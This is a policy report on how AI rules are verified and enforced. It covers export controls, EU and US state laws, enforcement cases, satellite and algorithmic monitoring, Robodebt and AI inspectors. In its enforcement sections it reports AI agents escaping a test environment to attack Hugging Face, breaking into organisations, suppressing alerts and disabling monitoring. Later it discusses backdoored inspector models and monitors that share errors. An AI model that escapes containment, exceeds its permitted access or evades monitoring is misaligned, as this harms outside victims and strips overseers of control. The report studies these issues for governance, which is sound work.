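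A company that rents computing power doesn't need to move any chips. In November 2026 the US Commerce Department's export-control bureau issued a rule meant to stop companies from evading chip restrictions by using data centres in third countries (BIS 2026). The rule took effect on 19 November, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). A supplier now needs a licence if it knows that a data centre anywhere in the world will give companies based in China, or in certain other countries, more than a set amount of computing power. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) cites an estimate that this amount equals about 750 H100 or H200 chips. The limit applies to linked data centres as a group, so a customer can't stay below it by renting a little at each.

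Under the rule, suppliers act somewhat like the employers who report Danish wages. The bureau expects them to keep records of who owns a data centre's customers, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). If a data centre refuses to give the information, the bureau presumes that the supplier knew of a prohibited use, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026). Shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil also need a licence because of the risk of smuggling, although American companies there can report monthly instead.

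It is uncertain how well this will work. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that the bureau had advised that renting out computing power fell outside its rules, and had supported a bill to give it authority over such rentals. The records would also show who has access to the chips, but not what they compute.

Export controls have mixed effects on a future treaty. Scher and Thiergart observe that if chips stay concentrated in a few countries, fewer governments have to agree to inspections. But the controls give China a reason to make its own chips, which American records don't cover. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, said in November that Chinese companies had ordered few H200 chips while they tried to develop domestic alternatives, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans,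 Bessent says*. He thought the companies were probably many years behind. If they catch up, counting Chinese chips will depend on access to Chinese factories.

### What governments have agreed so far

Some of the pressure for verification now comes from the AI industry. In an open letter of 28 July 2026, "Pacing the Frontier", leading figures from the major AI developers asked the American government to support tools for controlling the pace of automated AI development. Amodo presents verification technology as a way for the United States and China to control that pace without having to trust each other. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) had already proposed a more drastic agreement, under which the two countries would lead a coalition that limits the scale of training and restricts dangerous research.

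When asked whether the United States would pause AI development if the risks became intolerable, Vice President JD Vance said he didn't know, because China might not pause too. AI Frontiers' *Avoiding an AI Arms Race with Assurance Technologies* quotes the exchange to show why an agreement needs verification. Levi's account of conditional compliance would also predict Vance's answer.

The two governments have agreed to much less. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, reports that in September 2026 they announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", to meet by November, and a channel for warning each other about AI incidents. War on the Rocks (2026) points out that these arrangements include neither verification nor enforcement and don't restrain either country. According to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), a Russian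 state news report from 11 November, Bessent said in a speech that he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release.

Even the warning channel depends on monitoring within each country, because a government can't warn its rival about an accident that a company has kept secret. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the China specialist Paul Triolo says both governments would first have to require their large AI companies to report serious incidents, then agree on which ones to pass on.

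Later in November, Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen and agreed, by Bessent's account, that no major military operation should start without a human involved. VOA reports that no written statement from the talks mentions this. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) notes that neither government has explained how the understanding would work in practice. Compliance would be exceptionally hard to check, since an outsider would need to know how a rival's commanders reached a decision in wartime. Trump also said in Shenzhen that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI.

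Some people think verification between states is unnecessary, at least for now. Scher and Thiergart acknowledge that if export controls and strong security preserve America's lead, the United States could control the most advanced AI through domestic law without fear that others would develop it elsewhere. This depends on the size of the lead, and Chris McGuire, a former American security official, told a panel that China is close enough to believe it can catch up. Domestic law would also require someone to check what American companies do, and many of the same tools would work for that.

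Others consider arms control premature. War on the Rocks argues that great powers will hesitate to accept limits while they don't know what military advantages AI will bring, and recommends modest measures such as hotlines. Daley similarly argues that a country has no reason to give its rival early warning if it expects a temporary lead to become permanent. Daley therefore considers an agreement under which both countries declare large training runs and let a joint body monitor them, without limiting what they may build. Such a deal is possible only if neither country expects to win outright.

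These reasons to doubt that a treaty is near don't weaken the case for preparing the tools. Scientists from several countries spent two decades testing methods that later became part of the nuclear test ban's monitoring network, and they did much of this work before governments began negotiating the treaty. Daley thinks two decades is too long for AI and proposes short rounds of joint testing instead.

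Even with better verification tools, governments may still disagree about how much doubt to accept. In early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year to check a ban on all nuclear tests, and the United States wanted seven. Seismologists could say how often an earthquake might be mistaken for an explosion, but not how many inspections would be enough. The two governments never agreed on a number, and the treaty they signed that year did not ban underground tests.

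## Who can detect and punish breaches by AI companies

A government can pass a law that makes companies on its own territory open their files to inspection, without first negotiating with a rival government. The European Union and three American states have passed laws on the most advanced AI models, but these laws leave most of the monitoring to the companies.

### What the rules provide

The EU's AI Act covers general-purpose models, including those behind the main chatbots. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission's AI Office has been able to demand technical documents, test models, order corrections and impose fines, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). Companies with the most advanced models must also address risks of large-scale harm, such as cyberattacks and loss of control.

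In the United States, California's frontier AI law, SB 53, took effect in January 2026. New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027, and Illinois's SB 315 takes effect in stages from then until January 2028. The law firm Latham & Watkins compares the three in *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). All three apply to models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP and place the heaviest duties on developers with over $500 million in annual revenue. These developers must write and publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, and report serious incidents to the state.

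The federal government has only a one-page voluntary agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed on 29 September 2026. It calls for each company to have internal controls, a safety team, independent audits or evaluations, and a board committee that tracks whether problems get fixed. According to the news agency IANS, the accord creates no enforceable requirements, though President Trump called it morally binding.

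| Rules | Who observes | Who keeps the record | Who judges | Sanction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | The company; the AI Office, by requesting documents and testing models | The company, which must give the AI Office documents on request | The Commission, subject to EU courts | Fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher; orders to correct or withdraw a model |
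| California SB 53 | The company | The company; the state's Office of Emergency Services | A court, if the Attorney General sues | Up to $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act | The company | The company; an office in the Department of Financial Services | A court, if the Attorney General sues | Up to $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |
| Illinois SB 315 | The company; from 2028, an auditor it hires | The company; the state's emergency agency and Attorney General | A court, if the Attorney General sues | Up to $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |
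| White House Accord | The company's safety team and outside auditors or evaluators | A committee of the company's board | The company | None in law |

The American fines are small for companies of this size. A developer with annual revenue of $500 million, the minimum for the strictest rules to apply, takes in $1 million about every 18 hours. The EU's maximum fine for a company with annual revenue of €20 billion is €600 million. If that company thinks it has a 10% chance of being caught and fined the maximum, the EU fine deters breaches worth up to €60 million to it, while a $1 million fine deters those worth up to $100,000.

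*How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (Help Net Security, 2026) quotes Edwin Weijdema of the software company Veeam, who argues that an order to stop using an AI system until it complies could hurt a company more than a fine.

California also limits who can respond to an incident. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) explains that incident reports are exempt from the state's public records law, although officials may share them with the legislature, the governor and the federal government. Secrecy may encourage companies to report in more detail. But customers and insurers can't act on reports they never see, so the state gives up the kind of exclusion that the merchants' judge relied on in the model of the Champagne fairs.

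### Enforcement so far

The AI Office sent its first requests for information on 24 August, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer who represents AI companies. Other reports date them up to eight days later. One set went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data, and another asked about safety, security and outside testing, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. In November the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many safety incidents they had had and where these had affected the EU, according to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*. None of these requests is a finding that a company broke the law. The Commission has to ask the companies themselves how many incidents they have had.

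The AI Office may also hesitate to use its powers. Soares (2026) reports in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* that a Commission official promised "constructive dialogue" with companies. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a campaign group, warned that the first three to six months would set the tone for years. When the EU announced an €890 million fine for Google under a different law, Trump said the EU would pay "a very big price". Companies may therefore doubt that the Commission would fine them even if it detected a breach.

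The most serious American case began on 16 November, when California sued OpenAI. In July, OpenAI's experimental agents had escaped from a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. In the Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, the state accuses the company of misleading the public about its safeguards and of testing dangerous models without proper oversight. OpenAI replied that the suit seems to single it out for a problem that every major AI developer has found, according to the Associated Press report *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). No court has ruled on the allegations.

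California's claims against OpenAI, for unfair competition and public nuisance, rest on laws much older than SB 53. The state wants penalties of $2,500 for each violation by each defendant, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026). OpenAI has told the state that it lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. If the court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by each of the two named defendants, the penalty would be only $400,000. But the court could count violations differently, and California also wants OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from the alleged misconduct.

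### How the 2026 incidents came to light

OpenAI's technical report of August 2026 dates the attack on Hugging Face to 11–13 July. Hugging Face announced on 16 July that someone had attacked it, four days before OpenAI found that its own agents were probably responsible. OpenAI told the public on 21 July. According to California's summary of OpenAI's account, the company learned that it had lost control only after Hugging Face told it about the attack.

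Faster reporting rules would not have shortened this delay. SB 53 gives a developer 15 days to report a critical safety incident, counted from when the developer discovers it, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. If OpenAI discovered this incident on 20 July, it had until 4 August under SB 53, and would have had until 23 July under the 72-hour limit in New York and Illinois. Hugging Face had gone public before any of these dates.

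SB 53 may not have required a report at all. The main categories of critical safety incident involve death, injury or a catastrophe, according to National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026). The law defines a catastrophe as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or over $1 billion in damage. An attack on another company's computers would not normally qualify unless the model had also deceived its developer to get around safety controls. In August OpenAI asked California to make developers monitor models during training and testing for conduct that could break through a third party's security, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. The company had once opposed the law, according to Constantin's *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*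 (2026).

Other breaches took longer to become public. On 30 July Anthropic announced that three of its Claude models had broken into real organisations during cybersecurity tests. The tests went back to April, according to Anadolu Agency, so the public learned of some of them about three months later. OpenAI's announcement nine days earlier may have prompted Anthropic to re-examine its own tests. California also alleges that OpenAI's models obtained non-public data from Australian government websites in June. This appears to be one of the cases that OpenAI and others identified only after the Hugging Face attack.

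Some breaches are discovered quickly. In March an agent inside Meta exposed sensitive user and company data for two hours before somebody caught it, according to Srikumar and Nguyen (2026) in *We Can't Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here's What It Will Take*. But they argue that few companies can monitor large numbers of agents. Recording every step an agent takes produces more data than a company can afford to keep and process, and some of the records belong to other companies. Staff then have to decide which alerts matter. According to California's complaint, OpenAI reported in October that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and switch off monitoring.

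These cases are probably a poor guide to how many breaches go undetected. A company that suffers a break-in has security staff and a reason to complain, like the Turkana warrior who sees the man beside him run away. If a developer skips a safety test or misstates its result, no outsider notices any damage. Even the figure of 80 losses of control comes from OpenAI, and it does not mean 80 confirmed attacks on others. California says OpenAI refused to give details of all of them and answered its subpoenas largely with public information and redacted messages. OpenAI says it has cooperated.

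Evidence on corporate fraud also suggests that auditors and regulators find only a small share of breaches. In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010), Dyck, Morse and Zingales studied 216 alleged frauds at large American companies. Employees exposed about 17% of them, auditors 10%, and the Securities and Exchange Commission, the American financial regulator, only 7%.

### What regulators have to work with

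The Center for AI Standards and Innovation tests advanced models for the American government. Congress allowed its predecessor up to $10 million in the 2024 budget. The center has agreements to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft, xAI, Anthropic and OpenAI before their release, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, by the think tank CSIS. An executive order in June 2026 set up a wider arrangement for early access, but like the agreements, it is voluntary, so a company that wants to hide something can decline to take part.

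The UK's AI Security Institute has had far more money, with listed funding of about £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff in 2025, but it also depends on companies' consent. The EU's AI Office can compel companies to answer. The Commission put the Office's staff at more than 125 in 2025, but many of them work on research funding and other tasks. The Office has since appointed a lead scientific adviser to support model testing. These budgets and staff numbers may have grown, but none of the three bodies clearly combines a large technical staff with the power to demand access.

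China's Cyberspace Administration is in a stronger position before launch, because companies must first register many public AI services with it. By the end of March 2025, it had registered 346 generative AI services. The registration checks focus heavily on what a chatbot might say to the public. They reveal much less about a model that a company trains and uses only internally, and the 2026 incidents began during internal testing.

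The American states are newer to the subject. In California and Illinois, incident reports go to the state's emergency agency. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on putting SB 53 into practice, concludes that California needs more capacity to evaluate models and better information about serious incidents. Few experts are available. One of the report's writers now works at Anthropic, another at the California agency that receives incident reports, and one of its advisers at OpenAI.

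### Auditors, evaluators and insiders

Illinois tries to add an independent observer by requiring each large developer to hire an auditor every year from 2028. The auditor must check whether the developer has substantially complied with the law. According to CSIS, lawmakers in New York and California also considered requiring outside audits or evaluations, but removed the requirement before their bills became law.

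The Illinois auditor can see unredacted documents. It can't have a financial interest in the developer, and its payment can't depend on the result. But the developer still chooses the auditor and can hire a different one the next year. The developer can also restrict note-taking, and it sends the state only a redacted copy of the report, so the officials who could sue may know less than the auditor.

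An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat shows how much the choice of auditor can matter. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports that auditors hired by the industrial plants they inspected found 7% of plants above the limit for particle pollution, when the true share was 59%. For a random group of plants, the researchers assigned the auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a common fund and had others recheck some of their measurements. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant complied, and the plants reduced their pollution. An AI model's safety is harder to judge than smoke is to measure, so an auditor who wants to please an AI company can do so even more easily. Illinois could adopt the same reforms, since it already plans to charge developers for the cost of administering the law.

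An annual audit may also come months after a breach. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that outside evaluators work inside AI companies. Anthropic committed to this, and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, promised to match it, according to the news agency ANI. An evaluator in the building could notice within days that someone had switched off monitoring or started an undeclared training run.

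Much depends on whom the evaluators answer to. The resident inspectors at American nuclear power stations work for the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which moves them to another site after several years so that they don't grow too close to the staff. An evaluator invited by an AI company is in a weaker position if the company can end the arrangement or decide what the evaluator may publish.

Employees may find out about a breach before outsiders do, and the EU now lets them report it anonymously. Members of the public have fewer options, because the AI Office's general complaints tool does not cover the main duties on general-purpose models. Businesses that build on such a model can, however, complain about its provider. American state laws forbid developers to retaliate against certain whistleblowers, but Illinois protects only employees responsible for assessing or managing the risk of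 critical safety incidents, so an engineer with a different job who came across a breach by chance might not be protected.

Regulators also need to give companies a reason to report their own incidents. Suppose a hidden incident has a 20% chance of becoming public, which would cost the company $10 million. Hiding it costs $2 million on average, so a self-interested company reports it only if reporting costs less than that. Announcing California's suit against OpenAI, the state's Attorney General called the Hugging Face attack "only one of 80 known incidents", according to AFP's *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack, says it endangered the public* (2026). Other developers may conclude that it is safer not to count their own incidents. To encourage reporting, American aviation authorities waive penalties for many accidental violations if the pilot reports them within ten days. An AI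 regulator could similarly reduce the penalty for a reported incident and increase it for a concealed one.

A bill that two American senators introduced in September would create a federal AI Safety Board and allow penalties of up to $250,000 per violation per day, according to *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies* (Mills, 2026). A violation that went unnoticed for 90 days could then cost a company $22.5 million, so the company would benefit less from a low chance of early detection.

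### Could liability and reputation do the work?

Some people would rather have companies pay for the harm they cause than have officials supervise them. The economist Steven Shavell set out the main considerations in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984). Liability works well when a company understands its risks better than a regulator does, as AI developers do, because the threat of damages gives the company a reason to use what it knows. Liability also doesn't require officials to predict which precautions will matter. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) makes a related argument for requiring transparency first, because AI changes faster than detailed rules can.

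State and provincial governments are already putting pressure on OpenAI without needing a special AI inspectorate. At least eight American states have sued it over harm they attribute to ChatGPT. British Columbia has sued it over a school shooting, alleging that the company failed to report the attacker's violent activity on the service. A coalition of 15 states has also demanded answers about the Hugging Face attack, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*.

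But Shavell also explained when liability fails. A company can't pay more than it owns. If a developer worth $1 trillion risks causing $5 trillion of damage, it faces at most a fifth of the cost, so it will take too few precautions. A developer may also escape a suit because nobody can show that it caused the harm. Hugging Face could help identify OpenAI's agents as the attackers, but a victim without Hugging Face's technical skill might never learn whose agents were responsible.

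Reputation has a similar weakness, because customers can respond only to what they know. They also need a better company to switch to. If OpenAI is right that every major developer has the same problem, a customer who leaves after an incident may move to a company that has disclosed less.

### Promises without an enforcer

A company can also promise to restrain itself. In 2023 Anthropic published a Responsible Scaling Policy, in which it promised to pause developing more powerful models if its safeguards fell behind. In February 2026 it replaced the policy with a version without that promise. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that Anthropic would not pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

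Anthropic published this change, so nobody had to detect it, but no sanction was large enough to prevent it. Suppose a pause would cost a company $10 billion in lost business, while withdrawing its promise to pause would cost $1 billion in goodwill. A self-interested company would withdraw the promise. As competition intensifies, the cost of pausing rises, and the cost of withdrawing the promise may fall if rivals never made one.

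There is a reasonable case for the new policy. If a competitor is close behind, one company's pause may do little to reduce the danger, and a conditional promise that a company means to keep is better than an absolute one it doesn't. Like Levi's taxpayers, Anthropic would make the sacrifice only if others could not take advantage of it. But Anthropic, which would lose by pausing, itself decides whether its lead is significant.

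State law strengthens such promises only slightly. Illinois will require large developers to comply with the safety frameworks they publish, so the state could penalise a company that secretly broke its own rules. But a developer can still abandon a promise by changing its framework, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

A company could make its commitment more binding by giving up control over the penalty. It might deposit $5 billion with an outside body and agree to lose the money if it trained a model without the promised safeguards. It could not then avoid the penalty by rewriting its policy. But the outside body would need its own evidence of what the company had trained, and people with the expertise and independence to rule against the company.

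## Whether AI systems can supply the missing capacity

A regulator that can't hire enough experts might use AI to do some of their work. Enforcement requires detection, records, judgement and sanctions, and computers are much better at some of these than at others. There is already evidence from large-scale attempts to automate the monitoring of fishing, methane leaks, taxes and welfare.

### Finding boats from space

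Many ships broadcast their position through the Automatic Identification System (AIS), which was designed for safety. A captain who wants to fish illegally can switch the transmitter off, and many boats don't have to carry one. In *Satellite mapping reveals extensive industrial activity at sea*, Paolo, Kroodsma and colleagues (2024) looked for these boats in satellite radar images, which show vessels at night and through cloud. They trained neural networks, AI programs that learn from examples, to find vessels, estimate their length and identify which were fishing boats. Then they compared 23.1 million detections from 2017 to 2021 with 53 billion broadcast positions.

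Between 72% and 76% of industrial fishing vessels did not appear in public tracking data, compared with 21% to 30% of other vessels. In the tracking data alone, Europe and Asia appear to do about the same amount of fishing, but 70% of the fishing vessels detected in radar images were in Asia. Fishing vessels were most concentrated off the west coast of the Korean Peninsula, where activity peaked each May while China had closed its own waters to fishing.

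A boat without a broadcast isn't necessarily breaking a rule, since it may be exempt or in an area where satellites receive signals poorly. A boat that does break a rule may well go unnoticed. The method detects a little over 70% of 25-metre boats in an image, and the satellites passed over most coasts only about every six days. A boat of that size that spends one day in a closed area therefore has roughly a 12% chance of being detected. Over 20 such trips at random times, the chance rises to about 92%, but the satellites' orbits are public, so a careful captain can avoid them. The radar shows a boat's length but not its name, so an authority still needs a patrol or port records to know whom to fine.

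Two studies from 2025 used these methods to examine marine protected areas. *Little-to-no industrial fishing occurs in fully and highly protected marine areas* (Raynor, Orofino and colleagues, 2025) reports that areas banning industrial fishing had an average of one fishing vessel per 20,000 square kilometres at the time of a satellite pass, a ninth of the density in unprotected coastal waters. AIS missed almost 90% of the fishing vessels that radar detected, according to UC Santa Barbara's *Satellites show that strictly protected marine areas exclude industrial fishing*.

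Seguin, Le Manach and colleagues (2025), in *Global patterns and drivers of untracked industrial fishing*, included areas with weaker rules and found industrial fishing in 47% of them. Two-thirds of the vessel detections were untracked, and counting these vessels raised estimated fishing by 28%. The two studies are compatible, since many protected areas permit fishing. Seguin and Mouillot, in *Most industrial fishing in marine protected areas goes unmonitored*, also found fewer boats where the rules ban all extraction.

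But boats may stay away for reasons other than the bans. Seguin and Mouillot found that an area's location mattered more than its level of protection, and they suspect that governments often protect places where few people fished anyway. The Nature Conservancy's *Strictly Protected Marine Areas Can Effectively Deter Most Industrial Fishing* argues that satellite monitoring deters illegal fishing by making detection more likely. The deterrence condition supports this as a prediction, but Raynor and colleagues' data end in 2021, before Paolo and colleagues published their map, so few captains at the time can have feared detection by this method.

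### Alerts that nobody answers

The UN Environment Programme (UNEP) uses satellite images, AI and expert analysis to find large methane leaks, then alerts the government and company responsible. In June 2026, it reported that it had sent more than 5,000 alerts to 33 countries and that only 13% had received a response (UNEP, 2026). A response means that someone investigated and sent information back, so some of the answered alerts may not have led to a repair.

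Down To Earth's *Plug the leaks* (October 2025) reported just over 3,500 UNEP leak alerts and a response rate of 12%, up from 1% a year before. If these percentages apply to all alerts sent up to each date, the number answered rose from about 420 to 650 in eight months, while the number unanswered rose from about 3,080 to 4,350.

The few repairs have still been worthwhile. By November 2026, UNEP had confirmed that operators had dealt with 46 methane sources in 13 countries, according to Business News This Week's *UNEP, nations show real progress on reducing methane emissions* (2026). It equated the benefit to taking 26 million cars off the road for a year. In Algeria, an alert led to the repair of a decades-old leak.

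Thirteen countries now answer at least 80% of their alerts, and nine of them answer every one. Every country gets its alerts from the same system, so better detection technology would do little about the countries that ignore them. Many leaks would cost little or nothing to fix, but UNEP can't fine anyone. New York was in a similar position before 2002, when it knew which diplomats had unpaid parking tickets but couldn't make them pay.

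### Choosing whom to audit

Tax offices can already impose penalties, but they can audit only a small share of taxpayers. An algorithm could help them choose whom to audit. Using Italian data on sole proprietors, Battaglini, Guiso and colleagues estimate that replacing the least promising 10% of audits with ones chosen by machine learning would increase the evasion detected by as much as 39%. They had to train the algorithm on cases that officials had selected, which makes it harder to predict what audits of other taxpayers would find.

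A field experiment in Senegal had a very different result. *Algorithms and Bureaucrats*, by Bachas, Brockmeyer and colleagues, describes a year in which tax inspectors chose half of the country's audits and a simple risk-scoring algorithm chose the rest. Inspectors were 18 percentage points less likely to carry out the algorithm's audits than the ones they had chosen, and the algorithm's audits detected 89% less evasion. Another version of the study reports a shortfall of 47%, so the size of the difference is uncertain. The algorithm did not reduce corruption either.

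The Senegalese algorithm used fixed rules, but Bachas and colleagues estimate that even machine learning would have raised detected evasion only moderately. They attribute the result to the inspectors' expertise, the difficulty of the task and the limits of the data. An inspector may know that a shop that declares few sales is always crowded, but an algorithm can't use that knowledge unless someone has recorded it.

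Predicting who cheats is also less useful when most people do. Random audits in Pakistan found that about 80% of firms had evaded tax over three years, so a list of likely evaders would include most of the country's firms. The tax office would do better to identify the firms whose behaviour an audit would change most.

### Records that point to somebody

AI can make existing records much more useful. It can transcribe and translate handwritten forms, match different spellings of a name, and search more activity logs than any human staff could read. But it can't search logs that a company refuses to hand over or found too expensive to keep.

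Identity is a harder problem, because an operator can escape a blacklist by renaming an AI agent in seconds. Some researchers therefore propose certificates for agents, similar to those that let a browser check a website's identity. An agent would have to present its certificate before trading, and the issuer could revoke it after a breach. This would help only if each certificate identified a person or company that could not easily get another one. AI may also make identity checks less reliable, because it makes convincing false documents easier to produce.

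### A thousand false alarms

Suppose an AI system monitors a million events, of which ten are violations. It detects 99% of violations and raises a false alarm for 0.1% of innocent events. It will flag about ten violations and about 1,000 innocent events, so about 99% of its alarms will be false.

In general, the share of alarms that are genuine is

(d × v) / [d × v + f × (1 − v)],

where d is the detection rate, v is the share of events that are violations and f is the false-alarm rate. Here the result is about 1%. If violations made up 10% of events, the same system's alarms would be genuine about 99% of the time. So a monitor that works well against a common offence may be nearly useless for identifying who committed a rare one, and the most dangerous breaches of AI rules will, with luck, be rare.

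Punishing someone for every alarm would still deter people. Under the condition that allows for error, (p − e) × S ≥ g, a sanction only about 1% larger than the gain from cheating would be enough, because a violator is almost certain to be caught and any single innocent act is very unlikely to raise an alarm. A government interested only in deterrence might accept this system, even though about 99% of the penalties would fall on innocent people. Someone who performs 1,000 innocent acts a year could expect to be falsely accused about once.

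Human reviewers could check the alarms first. At half an hour each, 1,010 alarms would take one person about 13 working weeks. A second AI system with the same error rates could check them faster. If its mistakes were independent of the first system's, only about one false alarm would remain. But if half the false alarms had causes that misled both systems, about 500 would remain.

AI models seem to make many of the same mistakes. In 2025 Elliot Kim and colleagues compared many language models and found that, on one set of tests, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. A regulator that buys a second monitor may therefore gain much less accuracy than it expects, especially if both monitors come from the same developer.

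### When the penalty is automatic too

Software can freeze an account or demand a payment in seconds. Australia's Robodebt scheme showed the danger of a government automating both the judgement and the demand for money when people have no effective way to correct mistakes.

Australia's Robodebt scheme was meant to recover welfare payments from people who had understated their income. People on benefits had to report their earnings every fortnight, while the tax office held figures for the whole year. APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024) explains in its summary of the official inquiry that the Department of Human Services relied heavily on dividing the annual figure evenly across the fortnights.

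A student might earn A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lose her job and claim benefits for the other half. She correctly reports no income while on benefits. But averaging her annual income of A$26,000 over the whole year gives A$1,000 a fortnight, so she appears to have hidden A$1,000 in every fortnight she was on benefits. The department would then ask her to explain the difference, perhaps with payslips from years earlier, and could claim a debt if she couldn't.

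The Danish tax authority also compared people's declarations with employers' reports, and did so successfully, but both sets of figures covered annual income. Robodebt used an annual total to judge how much people had earned in particular fortnights, which the total could not show.

Officials had previously checked such discrepancies by hand. The new scheme removed this manual check to try to start as many cases in a week as the department had usually handled in a year, according to Information Age's *Crude and cruel shameful Robodebt findings laid bare*. *Accountability and justice*, a 2022 Australian Senate committee report, estimates that the government claimed A$1.73 billion in illegitimate debts from about 433,000 people. The government pursued about 381,000 of them for almost A$752 million, often through private debt collectors.

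Public criticism was intense by the end of 2016, but the government kept averaging incomes until November 2019. The following year it reduced to zero all debts that relied on averaging. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) estimated that the scheme cost about A$971 million to run and wind up, or A$565 million after savings, according to the Department of Social Services' *Minister Shorten press conference at Parliament House, Canberra*. TRT World's *Australia to pay $310 million to victims* reports that repayments and compensation have since reached A$2.4 billion. The Commission also found that the scheme caused at least three known suicides.

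Robodebt used simple arithmetic, so its errors don't reveal much about the accuracy of modern AI. A better system might have recognised that many people on benefits have irregular earnings. But the government could have learned this from its critics, and the Commission found that officials had colluded to hide the scheme's lack of legal basis. The ombudsman, the information commissioner and the administrative appeals tribunal all failed to stop it. More accurate software would have wronged fewer people, but it would not have made officials listen to the people it still wronged.

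The Commission recommended that people have a clear way to seek review of automated decisions, that independent experts be able to examine the algorithms, and that the government consider a body to audit them. It also said officials should generally not collect a debt while someone is disputing it. These safeguards need staff, which reduces the savings from automation. If one in ten of the 433,000 people had asked for a two-hour review, the reviews would have taken about 87,000 hours, or a year's work for more than 40 people.

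### An inspector that can forget

Coe and Vaynman argue that states rejected inspections to protect military secrets. An AI inspector might be able to check compliance without learning those secrets. Ilia Shumailov and colleagues proposed a general version of this idea in 2025. People who don't trust one another give private information to an AI model they all trust. The model runs in a restricted environment, releases only the answer they agreed on and keeps no memory of the rest.

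For an arms agreement, two governments would agree on a model and a question, such as whether a training run exceeded a limit. They would load the model onto a computer that both had examined and cut off from any network. The inspected government would supply its records, and the computer would output "yes" or "no" and erase everything else. In Coe and Vaynman's terms, this could raise τ, the chance of detecting a failed attempt to cheat, without increasing W, what a rival gains from the inspection, by much.

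Even a one-word verdict reveals some information. Twenty yes-or-no answers can distinguish more than a million possibilities, so the governments would have to limit how many questions the model answers and which ones. The method is much better suited to checking documents and computer code than to finding an undeclared factory, because the model can examine only what it is given.

The most serious objection is that whoever builds the AI inspector could rig it. In 2022 Shafi Goldwasser and colleagues proved, under standard cryptographic assumptions, that whoever trains a model can hide a trigger in it that no practical amount of testing will reveal. A government that secretly controlled the training could make the model answer "complies" whenever a certain pattern appeared in the records. Each side could bring its own inspector, but then one side's model might falsely report violations, and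 the governments would need another way to settle disagreements. They could instead train a model together, with both sides watching every step, which might work but would require some of the same verification that the inspector was supposed to provide.

### AI that obeys the law, and AI that reads the room

Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues argued in *Law-Following AI* (2025) that developers should design AI agents to refuse to break the law, even when their users tell them to. They worry about "AI henchmen", agents that are loyal to their owner but indifferent to the law.

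This concern matters because companies have so far needed people to carry out a fraud, and people may refuse or talk. In the earlier example, a fraud at a company with 500 employees, each with a 1% chance of exposing it in a year, had more than a 99% chance of being exposed that year. If AI agents replaced all but 20 of the employees and never reported anything, that chance would fall to about 18%. An agent that refused to take part could restore some of the lost protection. Its developer would have made m, the internal deterrent to breaking a rule in the condition p × S + m ≥ g, so high that p hardly mattered.

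However, employees have different backgrounds and notice different things, while thousands of agents may run on the same model. If the model misreads a law, they may all break it in the same way, and a monitor built from a similar model may miss the breach. An owner with access to the model could also retrain it to ignore the law. So someone still has to check which model is running and how it behaves, but checking a few widely used models may be much easier than watching everything every agent does.

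Laws also leave many questions open. Gillian Hadfield, who with Weingast analyzed law as a way to coordinate punishment, has argued that AI agents need to learn how a particular community applies its rules. Suppose an agent chooses suppliers for a shop, and a local politician urges it to drop one who opposed his re-election. The shop's instructions about price and quality don't cover this. Hadfield and her collaborators propose public institutions that agents could consult in such cases. These institutions might refer a question to a jury of citizens, or use a model to predict what a jury would decide and regularly check its predictions against real verdicts.

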